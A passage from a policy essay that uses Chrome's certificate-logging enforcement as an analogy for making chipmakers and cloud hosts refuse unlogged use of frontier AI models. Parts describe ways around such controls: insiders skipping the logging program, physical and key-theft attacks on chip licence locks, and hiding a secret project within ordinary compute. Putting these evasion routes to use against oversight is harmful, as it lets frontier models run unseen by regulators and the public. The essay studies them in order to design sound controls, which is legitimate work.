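Until April 2022, Chrome accepted a new certificate only if at least one of its receipts came from a log that Google ran. CAs usually collect receipts before they finish a certificate, so Google tended to learn of a certificate before any visitor saw it. As Hardenize explains, the rule ensured that Google had a copy of every logged certificate in its own database. Other people could read the public logs, but they had to trust that each log's operator had published every certificate it had promised to.

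Ristić (2022) recalls in *Chrome Removes "One Google Log" Requirement from Its CT Policy* that few organisations ran logs in the early days. According to O'Brien, Google wanted to keep the system stable while nobody yet knew how compulsory logging would work across the web.

The rule also protected users against collusion. A CA could issue a false certificate, and two log operators could sign receipts promising to publish it but never do so. Chrome would accept the certificate because it checks only the receipts. If one of the logs had to be Google's, the scheme would need Google's help.

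Google's enforcement worked only if Google itself was honest. System Transparency's *What happened at CT days 2020?* (2020), a report on a conference about certificate logging, objected that the logs were never meant to make everyone trust Google with the safety of the web.

### The outage of 30 November 2018

The rule also made CAs dependent on Google. If Google's logs stopped signing receipts, no CA could issue a certificate that Chrome would accept, even if other logs were running. This happened to Let's Encrypt in November 2018.

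*Temporary outage of Google CT Logs* (Belvin, 2018) gave Google's account of the cause. Google protects its services with an automatic system that blocks traffic when the volume looks like an attack. Engineers had moved several logs onto shared infrastructure, where the system counted their traffic together, but had not raised the limit at which blocking begins. That day Google's own routine jobs began copying certificates into the logs, at up to 1,000 a second each. Their combined traffic passed the limit, and the system started blocking CAs.

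The times below are in UTC and combine Belvin's timeline with Let's Encrypt's *2018.11.30 Production Google CT Log Submission Failures* (2018).

- 18:03: Google's system starts blocking and alerts an engineer.
- 18:05: Let's Encrypt's staff receive an alert that certificate requests are failing.
- 18:33: They conclude that Google is blocking their main data centre, and switch to a second one.
- 18:41: They contact Google.
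- 18:45: The second data centre has the same problem, and Let's Encrypt stops issuing certificates.
- 19:02: Google ends the blocking.
- 19:05: Let's Encrypt starts again.

Let's Encrypt estimated that 40,000 certificate requests failed. Websites that already had certificates kept working. The delay would hardly have affected a website that renewed its certificate well before the old one expired, but a longer outage would have been much more serious.

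Google's logs rejected 85% of requests during that hour but still met their availability target by Google's own measure. The system had not blocked the steady traffic from Google's monitoring tool, so the tool recorded no problem.

Doug Beattie of GlobalSign asked whether it was time to drop the rule, since any other log operator could fail with little effect on the web. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that CAs that spread their submissions across several logs had seen limited impact. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of Let's Encrypt answered that Let's Encrypt had used two Google logs, and both had failed at once because they shared infrastructure. On another occasion, Let's Encrypt counted 111 submissions that failed at two Google logs during a wider disruption of Google's services.

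### How Google gave up the rule

According to Hardenize, Google had said from the beginning that it wanted to remove this single point of failure. In *Chrome CT 2020 Plans*, the Chrome team made the change conditional on a stable and private way to audit receipts. Without its guaranteed copy of every certificate, Google would need another way to check whether logs had added the certificates they issued receipts for.

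At the 2020 conference, Google presented a design in which Chrome would send it a random sample of the receipts that users encountered while browsing. If Google did not recognise a certificate, it could ask the log for proof that it contained the certificate. The sample reveals part of a user's browsing history, so users would have to opt in. System Transparency raises the concern that attackers might work out who had opted in and target everyone else.

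Chrome began auditing receipts in March 2021, and the rule about Google's logs ended the following year.

CAs could now avoid Google's logs, but they still needed logs that Google recognised. Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, the Chrome team can remove a log "at any time, and for any reason." A rival operator's receipts are therefore useful to a CA only while Google recognises that operator's logs.

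### Symantec and Entrust

Google also decides which CAs Chrome trusts. In March 2017, the Chrome team proposed phasing out trust in Symantec's certificates. The team said that an inquiry into 127 suspect certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, insisted that the true number was 127, and complained that Google had singled it out when other large CAs had made mistakes too. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year. Chrome stopped accepting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, and their owners had to replace any that had not expired.

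In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Google cited years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Entrust said it was disappointed by the decision and remained committed to its public certificate business, but it sold that business to Sectigo, another certificate authority, in early 2025.

Entrust's customers had a much easier time than Symantec's. Chrome kept accepting certificates whose earliest receipt was dated no later than 11 November 2024, so websites could use them until they expired. Without receipts, a browser that wants to refuse only a CA's new certificates must rely on the date the CA writes in them, which a dishonest CA can backdate. An independent log signs the date on each receipt. Google could therefore cut off a CA's future sales without breaking its existing customers' websites, which makes it easier to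 act against a large CA.

Google was also judging a competitor, because it has run its own CA, Google Trust Services, since 2017. Critics in Europe complain that browser makers like Google both compete with CAs and regulate them. There is little evidence in either case that Google acted to win customers. The two distrusted CAs' businesses went to DigiCert and Sectigo, the complaints against them were public, and Mozilla also withdrew its trust from both. A smaller CA in a less publicised dispute might find it harder to tell whether Google had treated it fairly.

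### A longer rule book

All of a CA's other certificates derive their trust from its root certificate. Chrome keeps a list of the roots it accepts, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets the conditions for staying on it. From 15 September 2027, the list will normally include no more than two roots from each CA. Google is also removing roots that serve other purposes, such as securing email, besides proving the identity of websites. It wants fewer roots for attackers to target, and simpler systems that CAs can change quickly.

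Google also sets conditions on how CAs run their businesses. A CA must tell Google about a sale at least 30 days in advance, where the law permits, and must not assume that the buyer will inherit Chrome's trust. It needs Google's approval before it extends its own trust to certain outside CAs. Since June 2026, it has also had to state in its policy documents that it follows the latest published version of Google's policy. Let's Encrypt missed that deadline and reported itself in August, as aaron (2026) recorded in Mozilla's public bug tracker.

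Logging has become one of these duties. Under Google's receipt policy, an unlogged certificate still only fails in Chrome. But since 15 June 2026, the root policy has required a CA to submit the preliminary version of every website certificate to at least one recognised log before issuing the final one. A CA that skips this step now risks its place on the list as well as the sale of one certificate.

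Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, lost its place in Chrome under the single-purpose rule. On 10 July 2026, Google told the company that its root supported certificates for other services. The company found seven certificates that broke the rule, none of which had been used to issue a website certificate. It could not revoke them immediately without interrupting those services. clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, reported that the company would accept removal from Chrome and issue all its website certificates through DigiCert, a move it completed in August.

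Firmaprofesional did not blame Google. The company had ignored two invitations to comment on drafts, and its plan to separate its services had not accounted for Google's deadline. But a rule meant to tidy up Chrome's list had moved a small CA's work to a larger one. Google had also phased out an old root belonging to Izenpe, another Spanish CA, while Izenpe was moving its website certificates to an outside provider. These two cases suggest how Google's rules could concentrate the market, though they do not establish that this is happening.

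Some CAs object to the whole arrangement. European Signature Dialog (2023), which speaks for European CAs, argued that browser makers should not unilaterally impose their own preferences while ignoring European rules. Others complained that browsers were forcing everyone towards certificates valid for only 90 days. Scientists who disagreed replied that most certificates were already that short, and that shorter lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key.

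Google reserves "sole discretion" over its list and allows itself to extend several deadlines case by case. A CA that receives an extension has little reason to complain, so outsiders are more likely to hear about Google's strictness than about any favours.

### What held Google back

The requirement for receipts from two log operators applies to Google too, so the company can't hide a false certificate using only its own logs. This depends on the operators being independent, and new operators declare their own independence. System Transparency notes that two separate organisations might still share a country or an infrastructure provider. A government could pressure both, or one technical failure could stop both.

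Google also tests the logs on its list, for example by checking whether they ever remove entries or show different entries to different people. It discusses failures in public. When a log run by StartCom, a CA, failed to publish certificates as promised, Sleevi used the thread *StartCom Log misbehaving* (2017) to ask for an explanation and propose a date after which the log's new receipts would not count.

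Google's own logs have had errors too. After two of them accepted three certificates with invalid signatures, participants in *November 2015 Google 'pilot' and 'aviator' logged 3 certs with invalid signatures* (2016) argued about how much discretion Chrome had. One participant could find nothing in the policy that allowed any discretion, and Sleevi replied that a whole section dealt with violations. The public could follow the argument, but Google's Chrome team still decided what happened to Google's logs.

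CAs have more say over the root policy, though they have no vote on it either. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program* (2025), the previous year's draft went to the CAs on Chrome's list, and nineteen of them sent 98 comments. Google made changes and held a second round, in which eight CAs sent 21 more. Every CA on the list then confirmed that it intended to comply. The consultation may have worked, or it may be that no CA could risk refusing.

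Another limit comes from the CA/Browser Forum, whose members agree on baseline rules for all publicly trusted CAs. Google acknowledges in its policy that no single organisation, "including Google," can grant exceptions to them, so it can't excuse even its own CA. But it can add stricter rules for Chrome, as it did with the limit on roots, and the case-by-case extensions apply to those rules.

Finally, Chrome stops enforcing its logging rule after 70 days without a fresh list of logs. This assures new log operators that a copy of Chrome with an outdated list won't reject their receipts indefinitely. It also means that if Google abandoned the list, Chrome would start accepting unlogged certificates about ten weeks later.

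Google made a similar choice when it dropped the rule about its own logs. Older versions of Chrome would have rejected certificates that met the new requirements, so Google turned off the logging check in those versions. In both cases it chose to let some unlogged certificates through rather than block honest websites. The drawback is that someone could disable the check by stopping a computer from updating for ten weeks. The switch-off also doesn't restrain Google as long as Google keeps publishing the list.

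Developers of some other apps had used Chrome's log list to check receipts in their own software. Google does not permit this, because the apps broke when it made changes that Chrome needed. In *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists*, Google announced that it had frozen the version of the list these apps receive and would add two imitation logs to it, and it warned developers to remove the checks. Anyone can download the imitation logs' signing keys and produce receipts that the apps accept, without logging anything. Another company could make the same change to its list without telling anyone, and the software would go on accepting receipts that no longer proved anything had been logged.

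### Europe regulates the browsers

In 2014 the European Union created qualified website certificates, which government-supervised CAs issue after checking who is behind a website. Few websites adopted them, and browsers were free to ignore them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise these certificates and display the website owner's identity, in Article 45 of its revised law on electronic identification (eIDAS).

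The dispute grew after a draft leaked in 2023. Mozilla's *Industry Joint Statement on Article 45 in the EU's eIDAS Regulation* (2023), which Cloudflare and others also signed but Google did not, warned that browsers might have to accept CAs they had already rejected for poor security. They might also need permission to apply rules such as compulsory logging. A careless or dishonest decision by one member state would then affect people in all the others. Scientists who opposed the draft added that several governments, including at least one in the EU, had used false certificates to intercept traffic.

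The Internet Governance Project objected that the draft would move decisions about whom to trust from browsers to governments. European Signature Dialog said the law's purpose was to make browsers clearly show who owns a website.

The EU adopted the law in April 2024 as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183*. Its *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures*, reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), lets a browser maker act against particular qualified certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the certificates' integrity. The browser maker must then explain itself in writing to the Commission, the national supervisor, the CA and the certificate's owner. Google's own policy contains no comparable duty to a public authority.

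*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer et al., 2025), a study based on documents and 15 interviews, concludes that how much the law will restrict browsers depends on its technical details. The European standard allows two designs. In the first, the qualified certificate also secures the connection, and the CA that issued it must be on both the browser's own list and a government's. In the second, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate qualified certificate states who owns the website. Under the second design, a browser could demand receipts for the ordinary certificate and only display the information from the qualified one.

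*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025) permits both designs from 6 January 2027 and affirms browser makers' freedom to secure the web as they think best. Mozilla has already added a display for qualified certificates to its mobile browser Firefox Focus, according to Keeler's *qwacs ui for focus*. Europe seems to have taken control of what browsers must show about a website's owner but left them most of their power to refuse a connection.

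### An American court leaves Chrome with Google

The US Justice Department tried to make Google sell Chrome, for a different reason. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and the department asked him to order the sale. He refused on 2 September 2025, writing in *United States v. Google* that the government had overreached, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints. He instead banned exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and some other products, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

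The case was about search, so the ruling does not settle whether Google has too much power over certificates. Selling Chrome would have separated it from Google's CA and logs, ending one conflict of interest. But the buyer would have had the same power over CAs, perhaps with less money or expertise to use it well.

### How much of this power came from logging

Google would have much of its power over CAs even without certificate logging. The limit on roots and the single-purpose rule depend on Chrome's list of trusted CAs and on how many people use Chrome. Google might have written the same rules anyway, so their growth is weak evidence that enforcing a log leads a company to seek wider control. The case against Entrust is better evidence of a link, because Google used the dates on receipts to punish Entrust more precisely. Google could still do this after it stopped requiring its own logs.

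Google's decision to stop requiring the use of its own logs is encouraging, but Google gave up fairly little. The rule had given it early warning of false certificates, which auditing could partly replace. The rule had also exposed the web to Google's outages, and it brought in no obvious income. An AI company that enforced access logging could gain far more by exempting itself or a powerful customer. Google's record with certificates offers little guidance on whether such a company would give up that advantage or whether outsiders would notice the exemptions.

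## Could a chipmaker refuse unlogged use?

Every session with a frontier model has to run on AI chips, even one that an insider keeps out of the log. If the chips worked only with authorisation, they could stop such a session wherever it took place. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, looks like the natural candidate for Chrome's role. It already checks where some of its chips are, and it has stopped supplying at least one customer. But Nvidia says it can't switch off the chips it has sold, and no chip can identify who is using a model.

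### Alternatives to Nvidia

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies, chiefly Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures them. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, which they use in their own data centres and rent to other developers. Huawei sells AI chips in China, where US export rules restrict Nvidia's sales.

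These alternatives matter more than rival browsers did, because an AI developer chooses its own chips. A developer that depended on Nvidia for its ordinary work could still run a secret project on Google chips without locks. Locking every Nvidia chip would then hardly reduce q, the chance in the earlier formula that unlogged use works.

Google could build a lock against unlogged use into its own chips, but it also develops frontier models, so it would be checking itself. Nvidia is more independent, but the developers and cloud hosts it would have to refuse are among its biggest customers, and any that disliked the lock could buy their next chips from another company.

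TSMC is harder to avoid than Nvidia because it makes chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. It could refuse to make any AI chip without a lock. But TSMC would have no role in deciding who could use a chip after it left the factory, and Huawei could use Chinese factories instead.

### What a chip can report

A chip can prove its identity and show what software it has loaded. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes its software and signs the hash with this key. Someone elsewhere can then compare the hash with that of an approved version. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some controls could use security features that chips already have, without new hardware.

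Chips can also measure their own workload. Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and power consumption, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). The counters were meant for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them weak protection against someone determined to cheat.

None of this identifies a person. In the four-entry log from the start, a senior insider used the model at 11:30 with the cyber safeguards off. A server checked the insider's account and permissions, turned the request into numbers and passed them to the chip, possibly in a batch with other people's requests. If turning off the safeguards meant skipping a separate program that screens requests, the chip running the model would have done the same arithmetic with or without that program.

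The chip would therefore have to rely on other software to make the log entry. A developer could run its model through a program that submits each session to the access log and stops if no receipt comes back. Auditors would inspect the program and publish its hash. Whoever authorises the chip could then demand proof that the machine had loaded only this program. The server's ordinary processors would have to supply the same proof, since they run most of the program. Even with these checks, an insider who borrowed a colleague's account would appear in the log under the colleague's name.

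As a second check, an auditor could compare the counters' total with the work done in logged sessions. If a developer's chips did 100,000 units of work in a day and the logged sessions accounted for 92,000, the developer would have to explain the other 8,000. The counters alone wouldn't show whether that work was training, failed jobs or a secret session. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training among other kinds of work with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on people who disguise what they are doing. The software also wouldn't reveal why someone was using a finished model.

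### A chip that needs a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how to build a lock into a chip. The designer scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a simple function the chip needs, such as routing data. An authoriser outside the chip holds a private key for signing licences, and the matching public key is wired into each block.

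1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance by a set amount.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip no longer works properly.

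The chip stops when its allowance runs out, without being sent an order, so this works even if the chip is in a shielded building at an unknown address. The nonce prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

To enforce access logging, the authoriser would ask at step 3 for proof that the machine had loaded the logging program. Data centre operators would collect the nonces and deliver the licences, so most AI users would not have to do anything, just as most website owners did not when CAs began logging their certificates.

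The authoriser need not be the chipmaker. Petrie leaves the choice open and mentions national regulators or countries that have signed an agreement. If Nvidia built the lock but another body authorised use, that body would have the veto.

The lock would take up little space. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of its transistors.

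### Attacks and delays

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie considers lasers and sudden voltage changes, which might make a block skip its check, and ion beams, which can rewire a circuit. Any of these might defeat one block, but defeating thousands on every chip would be slow and expensive. The design is meant to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Petrie considers it harder to stop a government that openly attacks chips in its possession.

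Stealing the authoriser's key might be easier. The thief could sign unlimited licences, and the blocks would accept them all. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would stop working for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign jointly.

A broken connection to the authoriser could also stop honest users, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. But an insider who bypassed the logging program just after a licence arrived could then use the chip for days before the authoriser could refuse the next one. Shorter licences would reduce this risk but make the data centre more dependent on the authoriser. Let's Encrypt depended on Google's logs in a similar way in 2018, when an hour's outage stopped it from issuing certificates. A data centre whose licences ran out during an outage could no longer use chips it was already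 running.

Ansari discusses putting the controls instead in one guarded processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who broke into it would defeat all the controls. The enclosure would also sit between the chip and the outside world, and nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip down.

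Ansari classes both designs as "requires R&D", the paper's category for designs that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. By one estimate Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, and it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work began in January 2027, locked chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then more companies may be able to make advanced chips, and some may not cooperate.

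Chips already sold would stay unlocked, because nobody can add the new circuits to a finished chip. Petrie had earlier proposed a lock in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, which could be ready sooner. An attacker would have fewer separate parts to defeat, and Petrie acknowledges that a sophisticated physical attack might succeed. The owner would presumably also have to install the update, and someone with a secret project would have good reason not to. A developer could keep thousands of old chips for years, although they would become less competitive.

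### What Nvidia has been willing to do

In December 2025 Nvidia launched software that lets data centres track the location of their chips. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the company also dismissed claims that its chips contained a "kill switch" that could disable them remotely.

The chip industry has resisted even compulsory location checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to reveal when exported AI chips end up in forbidden countries. It called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more confident in private. According to Infobae's account of the interview, Nvidia's representatives told Foster during a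 discussion of the technical details that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster's word alone would be weak evidence because he wants to show that his bill is practical, but Nvidia's later conduct supports him on the technical point. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether a chip is where it should be. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery,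 but has not disclosed any penalty for a company that refuses.

A chipmaker might penalise unlogged use by refusing further sales. Nvidia put Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, on a no-sale list after being obstructed when it tried to inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over suspected smuggling of chips to China, and says it complies with export law. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed.

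This resembles Chrome's refusal, in that Nvidia stopped selling when it could not verify what it wanted to. But Chrome blocks the certificate itself, whereas a no-sale list doesn't affect chips the customer already has. Nvidia may not know who has them. Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

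Nvidia may also be setting rules for how customers use its chips. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that the company has limited the share of chips that cloud providers may rent out for Chinese AI development. If so, it could in principle make access logging a condition of sale. A developer that needed next year's chips would take that condition seriously, though someone planning a coup might not.

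Nvidia has commercial reasons to want more control over its chips. O’Gara and colleagues note that some customers have connected large numbers of its cheaper gaming chips to train AI, which breaches its terms. Better monitoring would help Nvidia stop this and sell more of its expensive chips. It has less to gain from learning which of a developer's executives used a model and when.

So far, Nvidia has tightened its checks under political pressure. It announced the new requirement, with input from US officials, three days before the Senate hearing and a week after reinstating Huang, who had resigned on 12 November, as reported in IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The requirement serves American export policy and doesn't apply to American cloud companies. It's therefore poor evidence that Nvidia would refuse a large American developer, or a part of the US government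 that wanted to use a model in secret.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. In June the Act's sponsor, Huizenga, proposed adding a further version to the House's annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

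Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that exported AI data-centre chips come with a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted them to a "destination of concern". Regular audits at the customer's site could meet this requirement without involving the chip itself, as could statements from a trusted American company that keeps control of the chips. The chip could also exchange signals with a computer at a known location, with the delay showing roughly how far away the chip is.

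Summaries of the bill differ on how far it goes. Infobae says it would only reveal where chips are, without any means of disabling them. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, which summarises the original 2025 bill, says Commerce would also study further controls and might add them. The June text contains support for both readings.

Under one clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a chip work only in permitted places. Lawyers could argue over whether Commerce may still choose to require such mechanisms, but the clause does not forbid chipmakers from building them. The same list of limits does not mention monitoring what a chip computes, but the basic requirement concerns only diversion.

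Another part orders Commerce to study possible improvements and report within two years. The study must cover ways to prevent tampering, and any other method Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. A licence check might fit that description. Commerce could then require improvements it found appropriate, but only for chips exported or transferred abroad.

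The requirements do not apply to chips in the United States. This exemption matters more for access logging than the clause about kill switches does, because an insider at an American developer could misuse a model on chips that never left the country. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user. That record might list the company that had the chip, but not everyone who used a model on it.

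The bill has weakened as it has moved through Congress. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original version gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first requirement, half the current period. The March version called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's text calls for it only as far as is consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself will write. Commerce could also waive the rules if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness, subject to further conditions about national security and the supply of foreign chips.

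The Senate's version of the defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. In November the Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. The same day Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. Negotiators could still change the wording or drop the measures.

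Foster wants to go further than the current bill. According to Infobae, he plans to propose next year that anyone operating an advanced chip should need a licence, which the chip would have to verify before connecting. His party will control the House by then. The proposal is much closer to Petrie's design than anything in the bill, but Congress would still have to make access logging a condition of the licence and apply it to chips in the United States. Even if the proposal passed quickly, suitable chips might be years away.

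### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without an account with the developer, and can try to remove its safeguards. The developer never sees the session, so it can't log or refuse it. If the user rents chips, the company that owns them might still refuse unlogged use. A user who owns the chips also controls the software and the copy of the model, so only the chips themselves could block unlogged use.

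A chip would have trouble recognising a published model, however. It could check the hash of the weights against a list, but changing a single weight produces a new hash. To be reliable, the chip would have to reject everything except approved software. Even a scientist running a new climate simulation would then need approval, and whoever granted it would have power over much more than AI models.

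A narrow rule would also miss smaller models. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Locks on these chips would leave almost every other computer unaffected, including home computers powerful enough to run a modest published model.

The need for a log is weaker here too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a few people having capabilities that nobody else can match, but those people's opponents can also use a published model. The advantage then comes from the number of chips. Someone with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of the model than someone with eight, so there is still a reason to watch the largest data centres.

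Nvidia, which designs many of the chips that run published models, is also moving into distributing them. The Next Web reported that on 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing and downloading models, for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the site open. As the owner, Nvidia could require users to identify themselves before downloading a model, or remove a model from the site. But anyone who already had a copy could pass it on, so Nvidia might learn a lot about who was interested in a model without being able to stop them from using it.

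## Could a cloud host refuse unlogged use?

A cloud host keeps its chips in its own buildings and rents out time on them, so it can lock a customer out within minutes without new hardware. A chipmaker loses most of its control over a chip once it has sold it, so Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle would be a more practical enforcer than Nvidia. But a host can't normally see who is using a customer's model, and the biggest hosts own shares in the developers they would have to refuse. Several leading developers also run their own data centres, so much of their work has no outside host.

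### What a host can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud hosts assist the regulators of frontier AI, much as banks have to identify their customers, watch for suspicious payments and sometimes freeze accounts. Hosts would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify what customers claim about their work, and restrict customers who break the rules. In one example, which comes close to a receipt check, a host could refuse to provide chips for a large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

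The table summarises what hosts can know, which the researchers worked out from interviews and from the hosts' privacy policies.

| Information | Does the host have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, internet addresses, login times | yes | often |
| Type of hardware rented and hours of use | yes | hardly ever |
| Power use and traffic between machines | yes | partly, but the work probably runs slower |
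| How busy each chip is | some hosts collect it | partly, but the work probably runs slower |
| Code, data and model settings | no | no need |

Hosts deliberately leave out the last row. Their customers want confidentiality, so hosts design their systems to prevent even the host from accessing a customer's code and data.

A host could probably use the information in the other rows to distinguish a large training run from a finished model answering requests, and to measure how much computing each consumes. Software has done well at this in tests, but the researchers mostly ran the sample jobs themselves, on a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

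None of this would expose the senior insider in the four-entry log. The host's customer is the developer, and at 11:30 the host sees that the developer's chips are busy, as they usually are. The insider's name and the lack of safeguards show up only in software and data that the host doesn't read.

The amount of computing a customer uses also reveals little about its purpose. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. One per cent of this internal work would cost about $59 million, enough to rent some 4,500 chips continuously for six months at an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour. A secret project of that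 size could look like an ordinary experiment.

A host knows more about how a model is used when it sells access to that model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their own cloud accounts, bill the customer and keep a fee. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The host could log these customers' use itself and refuse anyone who objected. But these logs would miss an insider at Anthropic, who has no reason to buy Claude from Amazon.

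For everyone else, the host would depend on receipts from the developer. It could check their signatures as easily as Chrome does, but it would have to trust the developer that the receipts cover every session. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will solve this by letting the host verify what software the developer's machines are running without seeing anything else. The technique needs more development before hosts can rely on it for frontier models.

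Until then, hosts can refuse only by cutting off a whole account. Hosts do this routinely, and Heim and colleagues rate it as highly feasible. They consider it impossible at present to stop the use of one particular model without reading the customer's code or data. A host could therefore refuse a developer that sent no receipts, but it couldn't find a single unlogged session and stop only that one.

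### What US law asks of hosts

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training highly capable models. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the proposal to a 2021 executive order on cyber attacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to also cover American customers who rent enough computing for frontier AI. Access logging would need that extension, because most of the insiders it is meant to monitor work for American companies.

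President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a text from March 2025.

Washington then turned to the narrower problem of Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, announced that it would drop the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, without the rule, no American export control would restrict renting computing power.

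To fill the gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote use of chips as well as their shipment. The Senate had still not passed it by mid-November, as Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* notes.

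BIS went ahead anyway with a new rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre abroad now needs a licence if it uses controlled American chips to provide companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more computing than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips would supply. A host can fall under the rule by taking on a new customer, even if it imports nothing.

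The rule also makes chip suppliers responsible for checking hosts. Before shipping, they need records of how the data centre verifies its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a violation (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Missing information is therefore enough to stop a sale without proof of wrongdoing, which is similar to how Chrome treats a missing receipt.

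BIS may have exceeded its powers, and a court may have to decide whether it did. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says that renting to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

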